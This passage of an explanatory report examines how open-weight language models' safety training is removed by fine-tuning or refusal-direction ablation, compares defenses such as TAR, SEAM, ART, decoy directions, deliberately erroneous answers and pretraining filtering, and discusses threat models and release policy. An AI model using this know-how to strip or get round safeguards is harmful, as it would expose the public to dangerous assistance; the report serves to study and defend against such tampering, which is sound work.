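Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or related attacks. One of them, trained with a method called CRL, held up somewhat better against harmless data, averaging a score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Both averaged 0.85 against deliberate attacks.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, to about 0.76, but it also greatly reduced the model's performance. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, roughly 60% below the undefended model's score of about 0.45. Eight of the 27 lost percentage points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TamperBench would reject an attack that reduced the score by even a fifth as much.

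Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defenses on three models, using the original default settings. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet deliberate attacks still scored at least 0.70 on average. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, the average attack score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the instruction-tuned Llama and on Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-tuned Llama and had no effect on the other two models.

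Some of these defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so the team also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, then searched for the best settings for two of the defenses. Against this attack, Booster lowered the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 and that of the Llama base model from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's score from 0.39 to 0.22. With full-strength LoRA training, every version still reached at least 0.82. The weaker attack resembles what could happen if a company overlooked a few harmful items in its own data, so these defenses may be more useful for limiting such accidents than for stopping deliberate attacks.

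### Attacks that the defenses did not anticipate

Defenses have also performed poorly outside TamperBench. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best withstand only around several hundred training steps. Methods that hold out longer tend to make the model much less knowledgeable and fluent.

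Several hundred steps is far more than the five that removed much of Llama 2's safety training in 2023, but Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They suspect that defenses fail partly because developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and suggest using a more varied set.

Kuo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and with SEAM, then attacked each model with directional ablation, which involves no fine-tuning. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. It adjusts the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for ordinary ones. A training step that makes harmful answers more probable should then make ordinary answers worse. Directional ablation takes no training steps, so it should not trigger this damage. The table shows the attack success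 rate before and after ablation.

| Test | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three tests. As with small datasets, the attacker only has to expose knowledge the model already has.

The figures after ablation are somewhat inflated, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. With a single edit chosen in advance, the success rate for SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. On HarmBench it was only 8% with one edit, but 90% with five.

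TAR's resistance is uncertain, even though it looks better in the table. Another of the paper's tables gives a HarmBench success rate of 77% for what should be the same test, and in a separate experiment on the same base model, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests instead of 26%. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of its apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

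### Defenses against directional ablation

Developers can simulate ablation during training, just as they can simulate fine-tuning attacks. Kuo and colleagues propose a method for this called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART calculates a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the weights to make those answers less likely even when the direction is removed.

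On a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the ablation rate from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.6% of the time without ART and 76.8% with it. When ART was combined with TAR, ablation succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. This was the best overall result in the comparison, but the model still answered many harmful requests after either attack.

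#### Decoy directions

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) instead interferes with the attacker's measurement of the refusal direction. It edits a few neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large decoy signal at right angles to that direction. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts then points mainly toward the decoy, so ablation removes mostly the decoy.

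If d is the difference that the attacker measures and r̂ the true refusal direction, the overlap between them is

overlap = |r̂ · d| / |d|

The overlap is 1 if the attacker has found exactly the right direction and 0 if the direction is unrelated. If the refusal signal has a strength of 2 and the decoy a strength of 20, the overlap is 2 / √(2² + 20²), or about 0.1. But a small overlap is not enough by itself to stop the attack. Randomly chosen decoys at right angles to refusal lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Decoys optimized against a simulated attack lowered it to 1.8%.

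Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with six trained defenses against increasingly determined attackers. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for DDO and three of the six. The automated tool searches through 200 possible edits to the weights. In the repeated attack, the attacker measures and removes a new direction up to eight times, and the table gives the worst result.

| Defense | Standard ablation | Automated tool | Repeated ablation |
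|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |

All four defenses do very well against standard ablation, but ReFAT fails almost completely against the automated tool, and none of the four withstands repeated ablation. Repeated ablation also lowers the model's quality somewhat. After eight rounds, the DDO model scored 5.82 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any defense or attack. The DDO result for repeated ablation comes from a version with more varied decoys, which protects better against repeated attacks but less well against a single removal.

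DDO's main advantage is speed. One run takes about two minutes on one GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defenses. DDO also kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% on models from six families. But Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker does not fine-tune the model and cannot obtain the version without decoys. This covers people who download a popular ablation tool and run it once, but not an attacker who fine-tunes the model on ten harmful examples.

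#### Unreliable answers after an attack

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will remove refusals and tries to make the answers they get untrustworthy. Training simulates ablation and teaches the attacked model to write fluent answers with a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or a missing step. Separate training objectives keep the released model refusing as before and answering ordinary questions normally.

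Seven of eight models met the criteria Russinovich had set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. The eighth model reached 20%, below the required 40%.

The defense also held up fairly well against the single-prompt reinforcement learning method that Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft had developed earlier. After that attack, more than half of the answers from a defended Qwen3 14B still contained such an error. The attack rewards answers for complying in detail, not for being correct, so it doesn't train the model to avoid the errors. StrongREJECT has a similar limitation, so a defended model could score as highly as an undefended one while being much less useful to an attacker.

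An attacker can sometimes recover the truth by comparing many answers. With 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests on Qwen3 14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5 27B. These rates come from only 24 requests per model. The defense also fails if the developer has already published the original model, and it does nothing against jailbreaks that leave the weights unchanged. A wrong procedure can also be dangerous in itself, and Russinovich says safe deployment would need stricter control over the false content than the study achieved.

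### Filtering the pretraining data

All these defenses leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas pretraining data filtering keeps it out. An attacker can still remove the refusals with a few examples, but then has to teach the model the missing subject, which requires data on that subject.

*Deep Ignorance* reports one of the largest public experiments of this kind. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. The team targeted scientific knowledge related to biological threats, not truly dangerous information, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public exam designed as a proxy for more hazardous material.

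The full filter has two stages. A keyword search selects documents that contain at least two terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. A small classifier then removes the selected documents that are likely to contain the target knowledge. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

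The stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search selected. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that used higher-quality data. The weaker version did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final stage, which removed 4.96% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining data more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

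Filtering worked without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. On exam questions with no answer options in the prompt, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for choosing among options.

To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents. Two passes took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models remained resistant throughout. They withstood more than ten times as much training as the best defenses added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples usually involves no more than a few thousand tokens, but those examples don't have to teach the model any new knowledge.

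A lack of computing power is unlikely to stop an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, and the team estimates that an attacker's dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Data on real weapons might be even harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effect on the model.

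### How much teaching a filtered model needs

The amount of data needed to undo filtering depends greatly on what counts as undoing it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the pretraining data most related to medicine. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

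The models and subjects differ, but the difference in measures probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while answering exam questions also requires knowing facts. A developer therefore can't tell from either figure how much data an attacker would need to get competent help with a difficult task.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the text of those documents less probable under the model. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each version of the model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one.

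| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the data requirement twentyfold, and its advantage grew with model size. It also made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. The obstacle is still low, because 2 million tokens is only about as much text as a few hundred research papers. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

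Rathi and Radford (2026) developed the token-by-token approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It removes medical words and phrases from otherwise ordinary documents, so it loses less useful text than removing whole documents. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting pretraining compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as models grew.

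Their fine-tuning results are less dramatic. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover its medical ability than one trained with token filtering, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained with document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* had found a much larger advantage for document filtering. Rathi and Radford also found that token filtering made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions, which counts against the worry that a model must understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it.

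Filtering also works on models that process biological sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modeling viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

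### Limits of filtering

According to Casper and colleagues, however, OpenAI researchers found their version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's widely used open-weight model. Whether filtering works may depend on how it is implemented, but developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one attempt succeeds and another fails.

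The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. It is unclear whether filtering can separate harmful skills from useful ones that draw on the same knowledge, such as attacking and defending computer systems. A developer who removed everything relevant to malware might also remove much of what makes a model useful for security work.

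Filtering does not make refusal harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* examined models that another project had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out, and they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. A model can learn to answer harmful requests from almost any examples of such answers. A filtered model that has lost its refusals may still help with fraud or harassment, because ordinary text teaches the necessary skills.

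A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with the supplied abstracts.

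An attacker could supply such text by connecting the model to a search engine. How much this helps on a difficult task is unknown. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding and using specialist information, and the same may be true of models. They know of no direct comparison between large models trained with and without knowledge of a subject when both can search for the answers.

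## What this means for threat models and release decisions

A safeguard that stops a hobbyist may barely slow a well-funded laboratory. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer therefore needs a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, what they want from it and what obstacles they face. Most experiments on removing safety training measure only how much data an attacker needs, but other obstacles now matter more for people who can download the weights.

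### Attackers and what limits them

In November 2026, the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts potential attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users run models unmodified and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune or edit models on a single server. Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build software agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

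The table combines the top two tiers into one and adds companies that weaken a model by accident.

| Who tampers | Main limit | Data needed to remove refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Company that does it by accident | Does not know it has happened | Whatever it planned to train on anyway |
| User of an already altered model | Hardware to run the model | None |
| Skilled individual | Computing power for the largest models | Ten to a few hundred examples or prompts |
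| Funded group | Knowledge that the model lacks | The same, at negligible cost |

A company that weakens a model's safety training by accident is training on whatever data its business requires, not looking for the smallest dataset that will remove refusals. Because it wants the model to stay safe, it can directly use research on how training data affects safety. For example, it can add refusals to its dataset and test the result.

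If the company doesn't check, people with worse intentions can get hold of the weakened model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) describes a well-meaning developer who publishes such a model or offers it through an API, giving malicious users access. The original model's developer cannot repair these copies. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that an update to an open-weight model helps only if the people who build on the model adopt it.

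Someone who downloads an already altered model needs no data and little skill, but does need hardware that can run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would fill about 160 gigabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Renting access avoids this problem. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that a company launched a subscription service for altered open-weight models in September 2026.

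A skilled person can easily find the necessary examples or prompts, so computing power is the bigger obstacle with very large models. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight high-end GPUs. To fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the team had to write separate code for a compressed version, and they could not apply directional ablation to it.

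Concordia AI and Z.ai conclude that the risk of people repurposing the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They are probably right about who makes the first altered copy, but they acknowledge that ordinary users can then download and run it.

For a funded group, removing refusals is a trivial first step toward getting a model to perform well on a difficult task. After that, the group may lack data. If the developer filtered a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, the group has to teach the model that subject, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether getting the data to do so would be a serious obstacle.

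The amount of data needed to remove refusals matters to companies that want to avoid removing them by accident and to providers of fine-tuning APIs. Once the weights are public, a higher data requirement offers little protection. A defense that raised the requirement from 10 harmful examples to 1,000 would be a technical advance, but public datasets already contain thousands of such examples.

### Altered models in circulation

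*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. This figure doesn't measure how many people use these models, or how many different original models people have altered, since one original can have many altered versions.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals can do some of these things, but that does not prove its maker designed it for them. In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available, with a claimed refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions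 about why it had removed one model and left others.

People who study or build these models disagree about how much the uploads matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training, says doing so only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers unrestricted mass distribution a different matter. Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 work on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker he feels torn.

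Woodward's distinction fits what is known about the different attackers. Hosting sites could reduce casual misuse by taking down altered models, because ordinary users depend on copies that other people make. Takedowns would do little about serious attackers, since a skilled developer can often make a new altered copy within hours. Licenses are even less of an obstacle. Concordia AI and Z.ai note that the original model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

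Altered image generators have already caused serious harm. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. There is much less evidence that altered language models have caused harm.

Removing safety training also makes less difference if the training was already weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests by the same team, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after they removed its safety restrictions. An altered copy would save an attacker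 some failed attempts, but many requests would have succeeded without it. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### The safety gap

A model that will answer anything is dangerous only if it knows something dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call effective dangerous capability:

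effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of questions about a dangerous field that the model answers correctly, and the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap for either measure is its value after someone removes the safeguards minus its value before.

In an invented example, a model has an accuracy of 0.70, and removing its safeguards raises its compliance rate from 0.05 to 0.95 without affecting what it knows. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, so the safety gap is 0.63. A less knowledgeable model with an accuracy of 0.40 and the same compliance rates would look almost equally safe with its safeguards in place, at 0.02, but would rise only to 0.38 without them, a gap of 0.36.

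To measure compliance, the team used 1,111 open-ended questions, written by a language model, about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They used the StrongREJECT judge to classify whether each answer complied. To measure accuracy, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which includes the biology exam in *Deep Ignorance*. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also compares the probabilities the model gives the four answer letters, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused.

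The team then fine-tuned five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

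Effective dangerous capability therefore stayed below 0.05 for the original models at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the original was already more compliant. In the altered models, it grew with size. At 95% compliance, it would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. These are upper limits, since not every altered model complied that often. The gap between original and altered models also widened with size in the Qwen2.5 family, which the team tested from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

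Tests of the original model become more misleading as models get larger, because better refusals can keep the measured danger flat while the model's knowledge grows. Tampering then exposes all of the added knowledge at once.

One weakness of the measure is that it counts lucky guesses. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 0.25 if it complied with every request. Correcting for guessing would lower the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%. The largest model's accuracy would then be about twice the smallest's, instead of about one and a half times.

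Other errors can make the altered models look more dangerous than they are. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, and this loss did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. Directional ablation caused no noticeable loss of quality.

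A determined attacker could also do better than these results suggest. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* notes that its datasets are deliberately small and may not bring out everything a model can do.

### Testing the worst case before release

The safety gap shows what an attacker gains by removing refusals, but a funded group could also train the model to be better at the dangerous task. OpenAI tested for this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025 by trying to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

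For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had the model practice capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the resulting models with other open and closed models.

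The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields under its own safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much more relevant test than measuring how often the released model refuses, because it assumes that the refusals are gone and that the attacker has money and expertise. But it only estimates the worst case, since a more skilled attacker might get more capability from the same weights. Attack methods can also improve after the release. Casper and colleagues note that a few examples and better use of step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised.

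Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organizations. Only the documentation for gpt-oss included tampering tests. Six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, at least briefly, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The families without published tampering tests included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Some of these developers may have run tests without reporting them.

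That survey ended in October 2025, and practice since then is harder to judge. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated one prominent 2026 release, GLM-5.2, but did not test a version without safety training. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no results on tests of its safeguards. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with the safety restrictions removed, after the weights were public.

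Z.ai has since endorsed such testing in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The two companies call tests of dangerous capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, the training methods, the tools available to the model or the form of release change substantially.

### How far open models lag behind

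How much a release adds to an attacker's options depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year and noted that it had been shrinking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

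A few months can still make a large difference. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Two newer closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38.1% and 40.7%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, scored 57.2%.

GLM-5.3 then closed most of the gap to Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's tests, which involved known flaws in web browsers. It produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Keeping one model closed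 can therefore give defenders time, but perhaps only a few months.

### Two standards for a release decision

Because refusals are easy to remove, one proposed standard is to release a model only if it would be acceptable without them. Concordia AI and Z.ai apply this standard to unrestricted releases, recommending them only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that someone has stripped of refusals or maliciously fine-tuned. They also argue that developers should set a lower threshold for dangerous capability in open-weight models than in closed ones. A closed model's developer can monitor use and block accounts, whereas an open-weight release reaches every kind of attacker at once.

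The other standard is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If an open-weight model only provides what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere, withholding it prevents little harm and sacrifices the benefits of release. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models function. Hospitals and companies can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive data there, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer did not design for them. Open weights also keep a few companies from controlling access to the technology.

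The standards can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a model would give a criminal real help once its refusals were removed, but an equally capable model is already available for download. The first standard weighs against release, while the second may favor it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss addressed both standards, because OpenAI assumed a malicious user with no refusals to overcome and then compared the results with existing models.

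A difficulty with marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single increase looks alarming, but after ten releases the attack would be about 63% more likely to succeed than at the start. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release.

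Comparing only the capabilities of open and closed models can understate the added risk, because a closed model with the same knowledge is less useful to an attacker if its safeguards work. The fairest comparison is between the open model without its refusals and the help attackers can actually get elsewhere. Few evaluations make this comparison, even though both standards depend on knowing what the stripped model can do.

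Withholding models has its own problems. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools for defense, rather than only a few closed-model companies having them. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's safeguards, agree that its capabilities can help defenders. A strict release standard may also achieve little if another developer releases a similar model.

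The worst predictions about GLM-5.3 have not come true so far. On October 6, 2026, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. An attack also may not reveal which model the attacker used, and nobody can monitor the copies that people run on their own machines.

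Casper and colleagues write that releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. They give no general verdict. The evidence on tampering supports deciding each release case by case, provided that the developer does not count refusals as a safeguard if a few examples can remove them.

Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest basing the amount of testing on how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while a simplified evaluation could be enough for one well below them. They also consider society's defenses, so a model that is too risky to release today might become acceptable once software makers have fixed the flaws it could exploit.

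### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages instead of keeping it secret or offering an immediate public download. It first gives access to a small group, then widens that access as it learns more. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend staged release or another form of restricted access for models in their middle risk category. If a model crosses one of their "red lines", they recommend suspending the release.

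In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which places few conditions on use.

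*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access more permanently, requiring organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that shortly after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills.

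Staging a release means the developer can still change its plans. It may discover an unexpected use, strengthen the safeguards or decide to withhold the weights. Defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws, but two weeks is very little time for that because organizations also have to install the fixes.

Staging a release does not make the safeguards last longer. Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Users who download the weights can skip the screening and monitoring and undo the training. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen made a similar point about enforcing safeguards after a release.

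A fine-tuning API can be one stage of a staged release, letting the developer watch how outsiders try to modify the model while the weights are still private. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using the API this way would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it hopes to observe realistic misuse. Developers normally screen training data to prevent misuse, so leaving it unrestricted makes sense only as preparation for a release that would remove the screening anyway.

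A more technical option is split deployment, in which some layers run on the user's machine and others on the developer's server, so the user can't run the model independently. This would make tampering harder, but constant communication with the server slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Developers could also tie a model to approved hardware or release it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's large open-weight models.

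### Rules and official evaluations

Governments have so far concentrated on transparency and risk assessment. In the European Union, the AI Act's Code of Practice covers open-weight models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. How well this addresses removable safeguards depends on what counts as an adversarial test, because a developer that tries only difficult prompts will not learn whether tampering can remove the safeguards.

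The European rules can also make someone who modifies a model responsible as its provider, if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals adds little or no capability, so the rule would apply only if the removal significantly increased systemic risk. The safety-gap results suggest that it can, especially in a large model. The rule would be harder to apply to an anonymous uploader.

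China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a governance framework that addresses open models. It calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These measures could help a careful company avoid accidents, but they would not stop someone who intends to ignore the prohibitions.

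In the United States, CAISI measures both capabilities and safeguards, but its reports do not set conditions for a release. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests cover only prompting and users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report about three weeks after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 also appeared after the weights were public.

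An evaluation done after release can warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but it cannot change who has the current one. Concordia AI and Z.ai treat responsibility for harm from a modified model as an open question, since the original developer, the person who modified the model, the hosting site and the final user may all have contributed.
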